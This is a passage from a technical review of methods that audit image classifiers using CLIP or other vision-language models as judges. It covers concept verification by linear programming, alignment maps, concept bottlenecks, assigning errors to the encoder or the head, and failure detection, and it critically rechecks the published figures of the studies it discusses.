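Mangal and colleagues use the mapped features to state rules about a classifier and try to prove them. Their language, Con_spec, has two basic statements. The strength predicate, written "wheels > ears", is true of an image if "wheels" has the higher concept score. The statement predict(truck) is true if the classifier labels the image as a truck. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these into longer rules, and a typical one is

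predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

In words, whenever the classifier predicts "truck", wheels should be more strongly present than ears.

Con_spec expresses logical operations such as negation outside the captions. This is useful because CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, as Moayeri and colleagues noticed when they searched for images by description.

Another statement, hasCon(wheels), means that an image contains wheels. Mangal and colleagues define it as "wheels" scoring higher than every other concept on the list, but in practice they compare a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image. Under the literal definition, no image could have two concepts, since "wheels" and "metallic" cannot both have the highest score.

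The rules have no meaning until someone defines the concept score, and Mangal and colleagues give two definitions:

directly: score = cos(CLIP(image), concept vector)

through the map: score = cos(W · encoder(image) + b, concept vector)

The direct score is based on CLIP's representation of the image, while the mapped score is based on the features of the classifier under audit. Mangal and colleagues call the alignment faithful if the mapped features equal CLIP's vector for every possible image, in which case the two scores are identical.

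Any classifier whose features are mapped faithfully to CLIP's would get exactly the scores that CLIP gives the image, so an auditor would learn nothing specific to that classifier. The auditor learns about a particular encoder only where the scores from its mapped features differ from CLIP's own, but those differences may also come from errors in the map.

### From a rule to a linear program

Proving a rule about a network is hard because the proof has to cover every possible input, and the network may have millions of weights. Mangal and colleagues avoid most of this work by proving that, under the mapped score, a rule holds for the whole classifier on a set of images B if and only if it holds for the head on encoder(B), the set of feature vectors that the encoder produces from B.

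The proof replaces the image with its feature vector. This doesn't change whether a strength predicate or a prediction is true, because both depend on the image only through its features. The same holds for every rule, since rules combine these statements with "not", "and" and "or". The theorem holds for any split between encoder and head, but it saves work only if the head is small. It does not apply to the direct score, because a proof about that score would also have to cover CLIP's image encoder.

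To prove the truck rule, the auditor searches for a counterexample, a feature vector that the head labels as a truck although "ears" scores higher than "wheels". In the following conditions, w is the unknown feature vector and z is its mapped version:

lowerᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ upperᵢ for every feature i

head(w) for truck ≥ head(w) for every other class

z = W · w + b

z · ears / ‖ears‖ > ε + z · wheels / ‖wheels‖

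The first condition limits the search to a region, and the last requires "ears" to score higher than "wheels" by a margin ε. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of z, which is not a linear operation, but that length cancels because it is on both sides of the comparison. If the head is a single linear layer, all the conditions are linear, and a standard solver finds the largest possible ε within a few seconds. If no feature vector meets the conditions even with ε = 0, the rule holds throughout the region. Otherwise, the largest ε measures the worst violation, but it grows with the length of z, so it is not a difference between two cosine similarities.

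Nobody can write down the region encoder(B) for all realistic photographs of trucks, so Mangal and colleagues use a box instead. The box allows each feature to take any value between its smallest and largest over a set of real images. A proof for the box covers any image whose features fall inside it, but a counterexample from the box may not match any image.

A made-up case with two features, w₁ and w₂, shows why. Two truck images have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "wheels" leads "ears" by w₁ + w₂ − 0.5. Both images satisfy the rule with a lead of 0.5. The box around them also contains (0, 0), where "ears" leads by 0.5, although there may be no truck image with those features. With 512 features, a box contains far more such combinations. A linear program finds its worst case at an extreme point of the region, where unrealistic combinations are especially likely.

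### The case study on RIVAL10

Mangal and colleagues audited a ResNet18 with 96.73% accuracy on RIVAL10's test images. Their judge was the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, which has a zero-shot accuracy of 98.79%. They fitted the map on the training images, and its R² on the test images was 0.786. They built each concept vector from about 70 captions.

Mangal and colleagues derived the rules from human labels for 18 attributes. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. For trucks, the relevant attributes were wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text, which left 12 irrelevant ones such as wings and tail. Pairing every relevant attribute with every irrelevant one gave 6 × 12 = 72 strength predicates for trucks and 522 over all ten classes. In a real audit, they expect experts to write the predicates, which would make image labels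 unnecessary.

Before attempting proofs, Mangal and colleagues measured how often test images of each class satisfied its predicates. The rates were high across classes, both for CLIP directly and through the map. The exception was "text", which often scored no higher than irrelevant attributes on trucks, even though most truck images in the training set contain writing. They recommend verifying only concepts that CLIP represents well. For the proofs, they kept only predicates that held for more than 95% of the training images.

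The proofs were much less successful. For trucks, the widest box covered the features of every image that the ResNet18 labelled as a truck. A box around only the correctly labelled images had smaller violations for every rule. Mangal and colleagues then grouped the images by which neurons were active. Drawing a separate box around each group, 11 for trucks and 10 for cars, reduced the violations further.

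Three of these small boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, had no violations. But each contained only one image, so the lower and upper limits were equal for every feature, and the proof showed no more than checking that image directly would have. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. They attribute many of the violations to unrealistic points inside the boxes.

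They also tried to verify CLIP itself, using boxes centred on the average CLIP vector of each class. The solver found a counterexample to every rule, even in boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. The violations rose from about 0.3 in those boxes to about 6 at two standard deviations. Because CLIP itself fails the test on its own features, a violation by the ResNet18 is weak evidence of a fault in the ResNet18.

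### What "verified" means when CLIP defines the concepts

Mangal and colleagues state that a proof is valid only for the meaning that the concept scores give the words. If the solver proves the truck rule for a box, the auditor knows that, for every feature vector in the box that the head labels as a truck, the mapped vector points more towards the average "wheels" caption than towards the average "ears" caption. The proof does not involve the wheels in any photograph, so if CLIP's vector for "wheels" responded to roads instead, the solver would prove the same rule by the same calculation.

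The proof also takes the map as given, so a valid proof can rest on a map with an R² of 0.786. Verifying, for example, that a small change in pixels cannot change a prediction is different, because those terms can be defined without a judge.

A verified rule also doesn't show that the classifier uses wheels to recognise trucks, although Mangal and colleagues describe rules of this form as checks that the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons. The linear program uses the head only to select the feature vectors labelled as trucks, and then compares their concept scores. A head that relied entirely on the background would therefore pass as long as the features of trucks also pointed towards "wheels". To test whether the classifier relies on wheels, an auditor would have to remove them from images, or change the corresponding features, and see whether the prediction changes.

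### When the map and CLIP disagree

A small example with made-up numbers shows how hard a single disagreement is to interpret. The image is a truck with visible wheels. The map turns the classifier's features into (1, 1), while CLIP's own vector for the image is (2, 0.5). The concept vectors are (1, 0) for "wheels" and (0.6, 0.8) for "ears", both of length 1. The mapped features give

wheels: 1 / √2 = 0.71

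ears: (0.6 + 0.8) / √2 = 0.99

CLIP's own vector has length 2.06 and gives

wheels: 2 / 2.06 = 0.97

ears: (1.2 + 0.4) / 2.06 = 0.78

"Ears" scores higher than "wheels" when the classifier's features are mapped into CLIP's space, but "wheels" scores higher in CLIP's own embedding of the image. The classifier's encoder may have failed to represent the wheels, or it may have represented them in a way that the map does not carry over. Both would produce the same four scores, so the auditor cannot tell whether the problem is in the map or the classifier. A high R² does not settle this, because the variation that the map fails to reproduce may lie in the direction that separates "wheels" from "ears".

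Mangal and colleagues found disagreements of this kind. CLIP correctly labelled one image as a plane, but the ResNet18 labelled it as a ship, as did CLIP's text vectors applied to the mapped features. In another image, CLIP recognised a ship, while the ResNet18 and the mapped features both gave "frog". Mangal and colleagues present the two images as evidence that the alignment is not faithful, but the map may instead have worked well and carried over the ResNet18's mistakes. The same uncertainty affects any attempt to use the map to attribute a mistake to the encoder or the head.

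If the mapped score fails to detect wheels, the auditor can label a modest number of images for wheels and train a linear classifier directly on the original features. If this classifier detects wheels on new images where the mapped score does not, probably either the map has lost them or CLIP's concept vector is poor. If the classifier also fails, the encoder probably does not represent wheels in a form that a linear head could use. This test requires some of the labelling that CLIP was supposed to replace, but only for the concepts in dispute.

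### A judge that recognises only the class

The satisfaction rates on RIVAL10 have another weakness. Each of the 522 predicates belongs to a class and is tested only on images of that class. A judge that could recognise trucks but not detect wheels might identify the class and then look up the concept scores in a fixed table, where trucks score high for "wheels" and low for "ears". It would satisfy "wheels > ears" on every truck it recognised, including one whose wheels were hidden by snow.

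A model that recognised only classes, but did so as accurately as CLIP does on RIVAL10, would satisfy all the predicates for at least 98.79% of the test images. High satisfaction rates therefore cannot show that CLIP or the mapped features detect the concepts themselves.

The same problem can arise in the map. Suppose an encoder kept only the class of each image. The best least-squares map would then send every truck to the average CLIP vector for trucks. That average presumably points more towards "wheels" than "ears", so every truck would pass, even though the features would contain no information about any particular truck's wheels.

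The AUROC results fit this explanation. Whether an image shows wheels or wings depends largely on its class, so a score based only on the class would rank images well for those concepts. Colours vary within a class, and Moayeri and colleagues found that colour scores were the least reliable. The features may still contain colour information, since most of the models beat CLIP at naming plain colour patches, although that test had only 11 images. A colour score can also fail because the colour belongs to the background. In one of their examples, a model that predicted classes from concept scores labelled a truck as a ship, and the score for "blue", probably from the sky, contributed most to the mistake.

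The auditor can separate the explanations by comparing images within a class. If the "wheels" score reflects wheels, trucks with visible wheels should score higher than trucks without them. A judge that recognises only the class would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each class, even if its AUROC over all classes together were high. RIVAL10 has the necessary labels for each image, although some classes may have too few exceptions, such as trucks without visible wheels, for a reliable estimate. Measuring CLIP's concept recognition directly would have the same problem if the test mixed the classes.

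### Why a concept bottleneck's accuracy proves little

Moayeri and colleagues also built a concept bottleneck model by training a linear layer to predict the class from the 28 RIVAL10 scores alone. It reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier given the human attribute labels. These similar accuracies may not be strong evidence that the scores represent the attributes.

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps a trained encoder fixed, computes concept scores from its features and trains a new head on the scores. The model's accuracy doesn't show that the scores measure the named concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions used to compute the scores with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, the random scores gave about the same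 accuracy as an equal number of concept scores from established methods.

Random scores can preserve the features. If the 512-number features vary in only m independent directions, then m or more random weighted sums of those numbers are almost certain to determine the features exactly. A new head can then undo the mixing and classify the images as the old head did. The 93.8% on RIVAL10 would mean more if 28 random directions did clearly worse.

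To judge the concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes with known concepts. They tested each bottleneck with a newly trained head and with an exact rule that derives the class from the concepts. The exact rule works only if each concept score measures the concept it is named after. DINOv3 in the table is an image model that they used with text in the same way as CLIP, and Grounding DINO is an object detector that takes text prompts.

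| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy with a trained head | Class accuracy with the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All the trained heads performed almost perfectly, which hid large failures in the concepts. Grounding DINO's 85% is also misleading, because each shape has only a few of the possible concepts and "absent" is therefore usually the right answer. The model often missed concepts that were present. The artificial shapes also differ greatly from the photographs these models were trained on, so the models may do better on ordinary images.

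The first row shows that many wrong labels can be harmless if the errors are random. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for a linear concept score fitted to a judge's labels, the fit is also the best one for the correct labels if

average of (judge's label − correct label) × feature = 0

for every feature. Random errors cancel in this average. Systematic errors, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, do not cancel if the features register water. This applies to text-to-concept as well, because the alignment map amounts to a linear regression on CLIP's concept scores.

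Concept directions can also lose accuracy when the auditor learns them from one set of images and uses them on another. On Elements, directions learned from abstract patterns had a concept accuracy of 98% on the patterns and 77% on the shapes. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this risk by training a simple classifier to predict from an image's features which set it belongs to. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimated difference between the sets is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 if it cannot distinguish them and 2 if it always can. The estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors and needs no concept labels for the images under audit. An auditor who fits an alignment map on ImageNet and uses it on, say, X-rays could run the same check, although Schmalwasser and colleagues did not design it for such maps.

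Their main experiments measure concept accuracy over all the images rather than within each class, so they do not test whether a judge recognises only the class. Elements would also be a poor dataset for this test, because its 36 classes appear to be combinations of shape, colour and texture. If so, the class alone would determine the concepts.

The condition above does not rule out such a judge either. Suppose 90% of trucks have visible wheels and the judge gives every truck a "wheels" score of 0.9. Its errors average to zero over the trucks. If the encoder also keeps only the class, the errors are uncorrelated with the features and the condition holds. The concept score is then faithful by this definition, even though it cannot distinguish trucks with visible wheels from those without.

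### A route that avoids CLIP

In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) object to using CLIP at all. They argue that an auditor who interprets a classifier through CLIP has to accept CLIP's measure of similarity, and that CLIP's biases can pass into the description of the classifier. Their example is typographic bias, CLIP's tendency to classify an object by the words written on it.

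They argue for this but don't measure it, and the least-squares map limits how far the argument applies. The map can pass on only what it can predict from the classifier's features. If those features contain nothing about written words, the map can't recover which words are in the image. The poor results on digits suggest that many ImageNet classifiers lack this information. But if CLIP gives "wheels" a high score whenever there is a road, and the classifier's features encode roads, the mapped score will have the same bias.

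The alternative that Sammani and colleagues propose, TextUnlock, maps the classifier's features into the space of a text encoder that learned from text alone. The map is a small neural network. For each image, it produces a vector, and the method compares this vector with sentences such as "an image of a goldfish", one for each class. Training makes the resulting class probabilities match those of the original classifier by minimising

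−Σ (classifier's probability for class i) × log(probability of class i from the text comparison)

This method needs images and class names, but not image labels or CLIP. The auditor scores a concept by encoding its word and comparing the encoding with the mapped features. Each concept's weight for a class is the similarity between the concept word and the class name, so the bottleneck needs no trained head.

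Across about 40 ImageNet classifiers, the mapping alone lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points. The resulting bottleneck model for a ResNet50 reached 73.9% accuracy, versus 76.1% for the original. These results show that the method preserves most of the classifier's decisions, but not that the concepts are in the images, for the reasons Schmalwasser and colleagues give.

TextUnlock is more prone to the class-only problem than text-to-concept. Text-to-concept's map learns from a full CLIP vector for each image, which may reflect whether a particular truck has visible wheels. TextUnlock learns only from class probabilities. These can show that a truck also has some probability of being a bus, but training does not reward the map for keeping details that don't affect them. The map that Moayeri and colleagues trained on ImageNet's classes had a similar aim, and it did worse on unrelated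 concepts.

Some errors that Sammani and colleagues report suggest that concepts do come from the class name. For the bird called a drake, the method found "Rihanna" and "lyric". Nothing in a photograph of the bird suggests a singer, so these words must have come from the text encoder's association of the name with the musician Drake. For the parrot called an African grey, the method found "Ethiopian" and "purple". They note that these words contributed only about 0.01% of the total class score, that correct concepts such as "duck" also appeared, and that models based on CLIP make similar mistakes. A more specialised list of concepts reduced the problem.

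The same doubt applies to more plausible findings. One of the strongest concepts for a dumbbell was a lifted arm, which Sammani and colleagues interpret as a known bias in the classifier, since many training images show an arm holding the dumbbell. They may be right, but the concept could also score highly because the text encoder associates dumbbells with lifting. Comparing its scores on images of dumbbells with and without an arm would show whether the score depends on the image.

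Some evidence suggests that the mapped features carry more information than the class alone. Sammani and colleagues used them to guide a language model in captioning COCO photographs, which contain several objects and also people, a category that ImageNet lacks. With a ResNet50, the captions scored 15.9 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, while those from an earlier CLIP-based method scored 14.6. The captions scored lower than the earlier method's on two other measures, which Sammani and colleagues attribute to differences in style.

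To check the concepts themselves, they measured how well TextUnlock's concepts agreed with CLIP's. The normalised mutual information, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.68 and 0.71 for three classifiers. This is a strange test for a method meant to avoid CLIP's biases, because a method that copied those biases would score higher. The two may also agree because both rely on the class, since both text encoders learned from writing in which trucks and wheels often appear together.

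## Using the judge's answer as the correct one

When a classifier's mapped features and CLIP disagree about an image, either could be wrong. Hu and colleagues treat CLIP as an oracle, meaning they assume its answers are correct, so they take a disagreement as evidence of a fault in the classifier. This use of a judge requires the most trust. Their case study uses a ResNet18 and the labelled RIVAL10 images, and we can use their figures to check how far CLIP deserves that trust.

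### Assigning a mistake to the encoder or the head

Hu and colleagues attribute a mistake to the encoder if CLIP and the mapped features give different classes, and to the head if they give the same one. For one photograph of a ship, both gave "ship" while the ResNet18 predicted "dog". This counts as a head error because the features still held enough information for the right answer. When both parts are at fault for the same image, Hu and colleagues count it as an encoder error, because changing the encoder means updating the head as well.

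The ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. The rule attributed 61 of those 145 errors (42%) to the encoder and 84 (58%) to the head. It gave no diagnosis for the other 18.

Hu and colleagues needed the correct classes to pick out those 145 images, but an auditor who has the correct classes doesn't need CLIP's answer. The 145 images were selected because CLIP's answer was correct, so the rule only checks whether the mapped features give the correct class. The auditor could run that check on all 163 mistakes. CLIP's answer would be useful if the labels were missing, but then the auditor couldn't tell which images CLIP had misclassified in order to exclude them.

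### Damaging the network on purpose

Nobody knows the true origin of the 163 mistakes, so Hu and colleagues created mistakes of known origin by randomising some of the ResNet18's weights. They then applied the rule to the images that the damaged network got wrong and CLIP got right.

| Damaged part | Called encoder errors | Called head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two neurons in each convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
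| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual block 3, with the block counted as encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Residual block 3, with the block counted as head | 438 | 3,809 |

When the damage was spread throughout the encoder, the rule attributed 91% of the mistakes to the encoder. The even better result for the head was almost guaranteed, because damage to the final layer leaves the features unchanged. The rule therefore has to attribute a mistake to the head whenever the mapped features already gave the right class.

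The head test does provide some information about the map, if Hu and colleagues used the same map throughout. The mapped features gave the wrong class for 101 images. The original ResNet18 misclassified at most 61 of these, so it classified at least 40 correctly. Its encoder had kept enough information for its own head to classify those 40, and that information was lost in the map or in the comparison with CLIP's text vectors. Forty is under 1% of the images that the ResNet18 got right. But the map may fail more often on hard images, and some of the 61 "encoder errors" could be map failures.

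When Hu and colleagues damaged residual block 3, a group of layers inside the encoder, the rule classified 3,064 mistakes as head errors and 1,183 as encoder errors, so 72% of the diagnoses were wrong. They then moved the split so that block 3 belonged to the head, and the number of encoder errors fell to 438, a change in the expected direction. They suggest that comparing several splits could help locate a fault by layer. They call the large number of head errors surprising and do not explain it.

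The definition of a head error allows for such a result. An error counts as a head error if the mapped features still give the right class, but the faulty weights may be outside the head. Damaged features may still map to the right class yet no longer suit a head that learned from undamaged ones. The tests also used much heavier damage than whatever caused the original 163 mistakes. Every damaged network got at least 4,247 of about 5,000 images wrong, while random guessing among ten classes would get about 4,500 wrong.

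### Looking for the concepts behind a mistake

Hu and colleagues draw heatmaps to find out which concepts are associated with the mistakes. Each heatmap is a grid of 324 cells, with the 18 RIVAL10 concepts along both sides. For a single image, the cell for "wheels" and "ears" contains 1 if "wheels" scores higher than "ears" in the mapped features and 0 otherwise. For a set of images, the cell contains the share of images with a 1. A differential heatmap shows the absolute difference between two heatmaps, cell by cell.

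The ResNet18 classified 474 of the 502 truck images correctly. CLIP classified 22 of the other 28 correctly, and the rule attributed 8 of these 22 ResNet18 errors to the encoder and 14 to the head. The average cell differed from its value for the correctly classified trucks by 0.115 for the encoder errors and 0.077 for the head errors. For the encoder errors, ten of the 72 comparisons that matter for trucks differed by 0.25 to 0.45, and most of these ten involved wheels or text. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has particular trouble with images containing wheels or text.

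Eight images are too few for that conclusion. Each image changes a share by 12.5 percentage points, so the largest differences amount to about two to four trucks. Chance also produces bigger differences in smaller groups. If all the differences were noise, the average difference for 8 images would be about √(14/8) = 1.3 times the average for 14, and the observed ratio is 1.5. The "text" scores were unreliable even on trucks that the ResNet18 classified correctly.

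The heatmaps are not an independent check of the rule either. The rule selects encoder errors because their mapped features point to the wrong class, and the heatmaps describe those same features. If the map mistakenly placed a truck near "frog", the truck's heatmap would still show unusual concepts.

### Flagging mistakes while the classifier is running

Hu and colleagues also use heatmaps to warn of mistakes on new images, when no correct class is available. For each class that the ResNet18 can predict, they prepare one heatmap from correctly classified images and one from misclassified images. They turn every cell into 1 if its share is at least 0.6 and into 0 otherwise. A new image has its own grid of zeros and ones, which they compare with each prepared heatmap:

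overlap = cells with 1 in both grids / cells with 1 in at least one grid

If the overlap with the "misclassified" heatmap is larger, the check flags the image. It takes little compute because it uses the alignment map but not CLIP's image encoder.

Hu and colleagues claim in their introduction that their check detects both ordinary misclassifications and adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes designed to fool a classifier, with about 80% accuracy. For three of the adversarial attacks, the average of the share of altered images detected and the share of clean images passed was between 74% and 84%, which fits the claim. For a fourth attack, the check caught only 9.7% of the altered images. The ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of the altered images correctly, so there was little to detect in the heatmaps.

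The results for ordinary misclassifications are inconsistent. The check detected at least 0.50 of the mistakes in every class, but the table's total row gives 0.163. A total over all images has to lie between the lowest and highest class values, so 0.163 cannot summarise the rows above it. The total row also gives 0.951 for the share of correct classifications that the check passed, which is higher than nine of the ten class values. Hu and colleagues say that they had few misclassified images and that this lowers the total detection accuracy. That could explain a poor result, but not a total below every class value.

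The class values are very uncertain. Hu and colleagues used 75% of the images to build the heatmaps and tested them on the other 25%, which left about 41 misclassified images, or roughly four per class. They also chose the threshold of 0.6 because it gave the highest detection accuracy, so the results may be optimistic.

Under either version of the results, about nine in ten warnings would be false alarms. The test included about 1,209 correctly classified images. Based on the total row, the check would flag about 7 mistakes and 59 correct classifications. Based on the simple averages of the class rows, which have it detecting 74% of mistakes and passing 72% of correct classifications, it would flag about 30 mistakes and 336 correct classifications.

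### Mistakes that the judge shares

CLIP's accuracy of 98.79% on RIVAL10 makes it look like a safe oracle, but that figure is an average over all the test images. Here is how often it was wrong on the images that the ResNet18 misclassified (our arithmetic from the published figures):

CLIP's error rate on all images: 1.21%

CLIP's error rate on the ResNet18's mistakes: 18 / 163 = 11%

expected number of shared errors if the errors were independent: 163 × 0.0121 ≈ 2

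CLIP was therefore wrong about nine times as often on the images for which Hu and colleagues needed it as on the test set overall. This gap can arise without any hidden connection between the models, because a blurred or partly covered object is hard for both, and an auditor who looks only at the classifier's mistakes selects for hard images.

Researchers often measure such overlap with error consistency, written κ. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance, given their accuracies. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance. The RIVAL10 figures give a κ of about 0.15. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) used κ to compare image models trained with labels and without them, and found as much overlap between the two groups as within each. Different training therefore does not guarantee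 that a judge's errors are independent of the classifier's.

Adding another judge may not help much. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows examples in which three independently trained VLMs gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while ignoring the relevant part of the image. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. If the same holds for VLMs, a more accurate judge would make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would match a good classifier's errors.

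Shared errors can also make a classifier look better than it is. If the auditor uses the judge's class as the correct one for every image,

measured accuracy − true accuracy = share of images with the same wrong answer from both − share on which only the judge is wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language-model judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. On RIVAL10, CLIP would instead underestimate the ResNet18's accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points, because it is wrong on about 42 images that the ResNet18 gets right, while the two give the same wrong answer on at most 18. Since the direction of the error can vary, the paper recommends checking each pair of model and judge against correct answers.

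### When disagreement is a useful warning

Hu and colleagues mention that CLIP itself could flag mistakes at runtime, but they consider it too slow. Their figures suggest that it would have worked much better than the heatmaps. Flagging every image on which the ResNet18 and CLIP disagreed would catch at least 145 of the 163 mistakes (89%), along with about 42 correct classifications. Roughly a fifth of the flags would therefore be false. Without labels, the auditor could not tell which flags were false, and the rule would attribute errors to the encoder or the head on images that the ResNet18 had classified correctly.

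This result depends on CLIP being more accurate than the classifier, which is not always the case. Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues (2024) tested disagreement with zero-shot CLIP as a way to detect the classifier's failures in *DECIDER* and found it highly ineffective. They measured detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The appendix gives an MCC of −0.01 with captions for the classes and 0.02 with captions for their attributes. The RIVAL10 figures would give an MCC of at least 0.82.

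Subramanyam and colleagues wanted a second model that was closer to the classifier. They had GPT-3 list visual attributes for each class, such as whiskers for cats, and then trained a copy of the classifier's later layers. The copy takes the original's early features as input and produces a vector in CLIP's space. Its score for a class is the average or maximum similarity between that vector and the class's attributes. They trained it on the correct labels, and the attributes were meant to steer it away from cues such as the background.

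The disagreement between the two models is

−Σ (classifier's probability for class i) × log(new model's probability for class i)

and a high value signals a likely mistake. To set the cut-off, Subramanyam and colleagues use labelled validation images and choose the value at which the share of images that pass matches the classifier's accuracy.

On Waterbirds, this method had an MCC of 0.46, compared with 0.28 for the best simple baseline, which measures how uncertain the classifier's own probabilities are. The method detected 61% of the mistakes and passed 86% of the correct classifications. On CIFAR-100, its advantage was much smaller, with an MCC of 0.53 versus 0.51. The method may therefore be most useful when the classifier relies on a spurious correlation and is confident in its mistakes.

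It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from language. Subramanyam and colleagues also altered and mixed the training images to make the new model more robust. When they left out this step on CIFAR-100, the MCC fell from 0.53 to 0.27, well below the simple baseline. Removing five attributes per class on Waterbirds lowered the MCC from 0.45 to 0.33, so the attributes do have some effect. Training the same second model on the same altered images without any text could separate the two effects.

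### Images that the judge does not know well

A classifier often needs an audit because it will be used on unusual images, such as X-rays or factory photographs, and CLIP's training data may include few images like these. Even a change in brightness can be a problem. Hu and colleagues report that their version of CLIP had a robust accuracy of only 14.8% under such changes, so they could not use it as an oracle for those images.

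Subramanyam and colleagues tested their detector on image styles that the classifier had not seen in training. With a classifier trained on sketches and tested on photographs, one version of the detector flagged nearly everything. It caught 98.5% of the mistakes but passed only 11.5% of the correct classifications. Its MCC of 0.21 was still better than the baselines' values of about zero. These tests are weak evidence about a judge's blind spots, because photographs, sketches and cartoons are all common on the internet, where CLIP's training data came from.

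Research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, provides related evidence. *COOkeD* (2025) compares zero-shot CLIP with ordinary classifiers on this task. In an unfamiliar domain where the unknown classes resembled the known ones, CLIP did very poorly, and a ResNet18 trained on images of textures did much better. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that every CLIP-based method it tested performed significantly worse when the style or setting of the images changed. Both results make it risky to assume that CLIP is more reliable than a specialised classifier, though neither measures how well disagreement detects misclassifications.

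CLIP can also miss what makes an image hard for a particular classifier. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that a classifier may rely on colour, texture or background, and can then be confident about images that share those cues with its training classes, even if CLIP rates them as very different. CLIP also has trouble with fine distinctions, such as between aircraft variants or car models.

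An auditor could try to predict when the judge is wrong and discard those answers. *ViLU* (2025) tests such predictions for zero-shot CLIP on 13 image datasets. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025), which includes satellite and aerial images, uses the ranking of concept scores, on the reasoning that a model that recognises a camel should also recognise its hump. *FailSAE* (2026) trains a predictor on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial images, which requires examples where the model's answer is known to be right or wrong. Discarding doubtful answers would make the remaining ones more reliable, but would probably also leave out many of the hard images that the audit is about.

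### Warning signs in the classifier's own features

Comparing a classifier with a VLM is worthwhile only if their disagreements reveal mistakes that the classifier's own output would miss. The usual baseline is the classifier's highest class probability. Shin and Kim (2026) improve on it without a VLM in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They remove the 512 directions in which the features vary most, since these mainly carry information that the class probability already reflects. In the remaining directions, they measure the distance from a new image to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. A large distance means the image is unusual for that class.

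They convert the distance and the class probability into percentiles and combine them:

score = w × log(percentile for probability) + (1 − w) × log(percentile for typicality)

The weight w is chosen on ordinary labelled validation images. In 382 of 385 test conditions with changed images, across five networks, the combined score did at least as well as the class probability alone. The gains were largest on natural changes, such as unusual photographs and artistic renderings, and smallest where the class probability already worked well.

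This method does not name a concept, and it cannot work unchanged on Hu and colleagues' ResNet18, whose features have only 512 directions to begin with. But it avoids a judge's blind spots. An auditor with a labelled sample from the intended setting can run both methods on it and count the mistakes that only the VLM catches.

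## Testing whether the judge recognises the concepts

An auditor who plans to tag images with a VLM should first test it on images that people have labelled, to find out which concepts it can tag reliably. The test needs perhaps a few hundred labels for each concept, far fewer than labelling a whole image collection would take.

### A test within each class

To test whether the judge recognises the concept "snow" in images of the class "truck", the auditor draws truck images at random from those under audit, asks people to mark the ones that show snow, and runs the judge on the same images. Comparing the two sets of answers gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity for snow in truck images. The auditor repeats this for each concept and class in the audit, and for each population that matters, such as photographs taken at night or X-rays from a particular hospital.

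The annotators should not see the judge's answers, since they may accept an existing answer too readily. At least two of them should label each image, because a concept on which people disagree has no reliable correct answer. If CLIP is the judge, the auditor has to choose the wording and the cut-off on one set of images and measure the rates on another. Reporting the rates separately for images that the classifier got right and wrong also helps, since the judge's errors may not be independent of the classifier's.

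The number of labels limits how precise the rates are. If the judge flags 85 of 100 snowy trucks, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 77% to 91%.

For a rare concept, a random draw may contain only a handful of examples. The auditor can then sample flagged and unflagged images separately, but has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 trucks, and annotators find snow in 80 of 100 flagged trucks and in 2 of 100 unflagged ones:

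snowy trucks that the judge flagged: 500 × 0.80 = 400

snowy trucks that the judge missed: 9,500 × 0.02 = 190

sensitivity: 400 / (400 + 190) = 68%

Without the weighting, the auditor would count 80 of 82 snowy trucks as found and report a sensitivity of 98%. Even the weighted estimate of 68% is very uncertain. Finding two snowy trucks in 100 unflagged images is compatible with a true share of about 0.2% to 7%, which would put the sensitivity anywhere from 95% down to 37%. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into the unflagged images.

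A judge could achieve high satisfaction rates on the RIVAL10 predicates by recognising the class alone. It could also achieve high sensitivity and specificity this way if the test mixes classes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 trucks have visible wheels, and the auditor adds 1,000 frogs as images without wheels. A judge that flags every truck and no frog has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 1,000/1,100, or 91%. Among the trucks alone, its specificity is 0%, because it flags all 100 trucks whose wheels are hidden. The auditor therefore could not use this judge to compare trucks with and without visible wheels.

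### CLIP's scores when the class stays the same

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on CLIP in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each comparison, they chose a part and both a class that usually has it and a class that never does. One comparison used Model T cars with a visible wheel, Model T cars with no visible wheel, and turnstiles. They drew images at random from each group, computed each group's average CLIP score for "wheel", and repeated the draw ten times.

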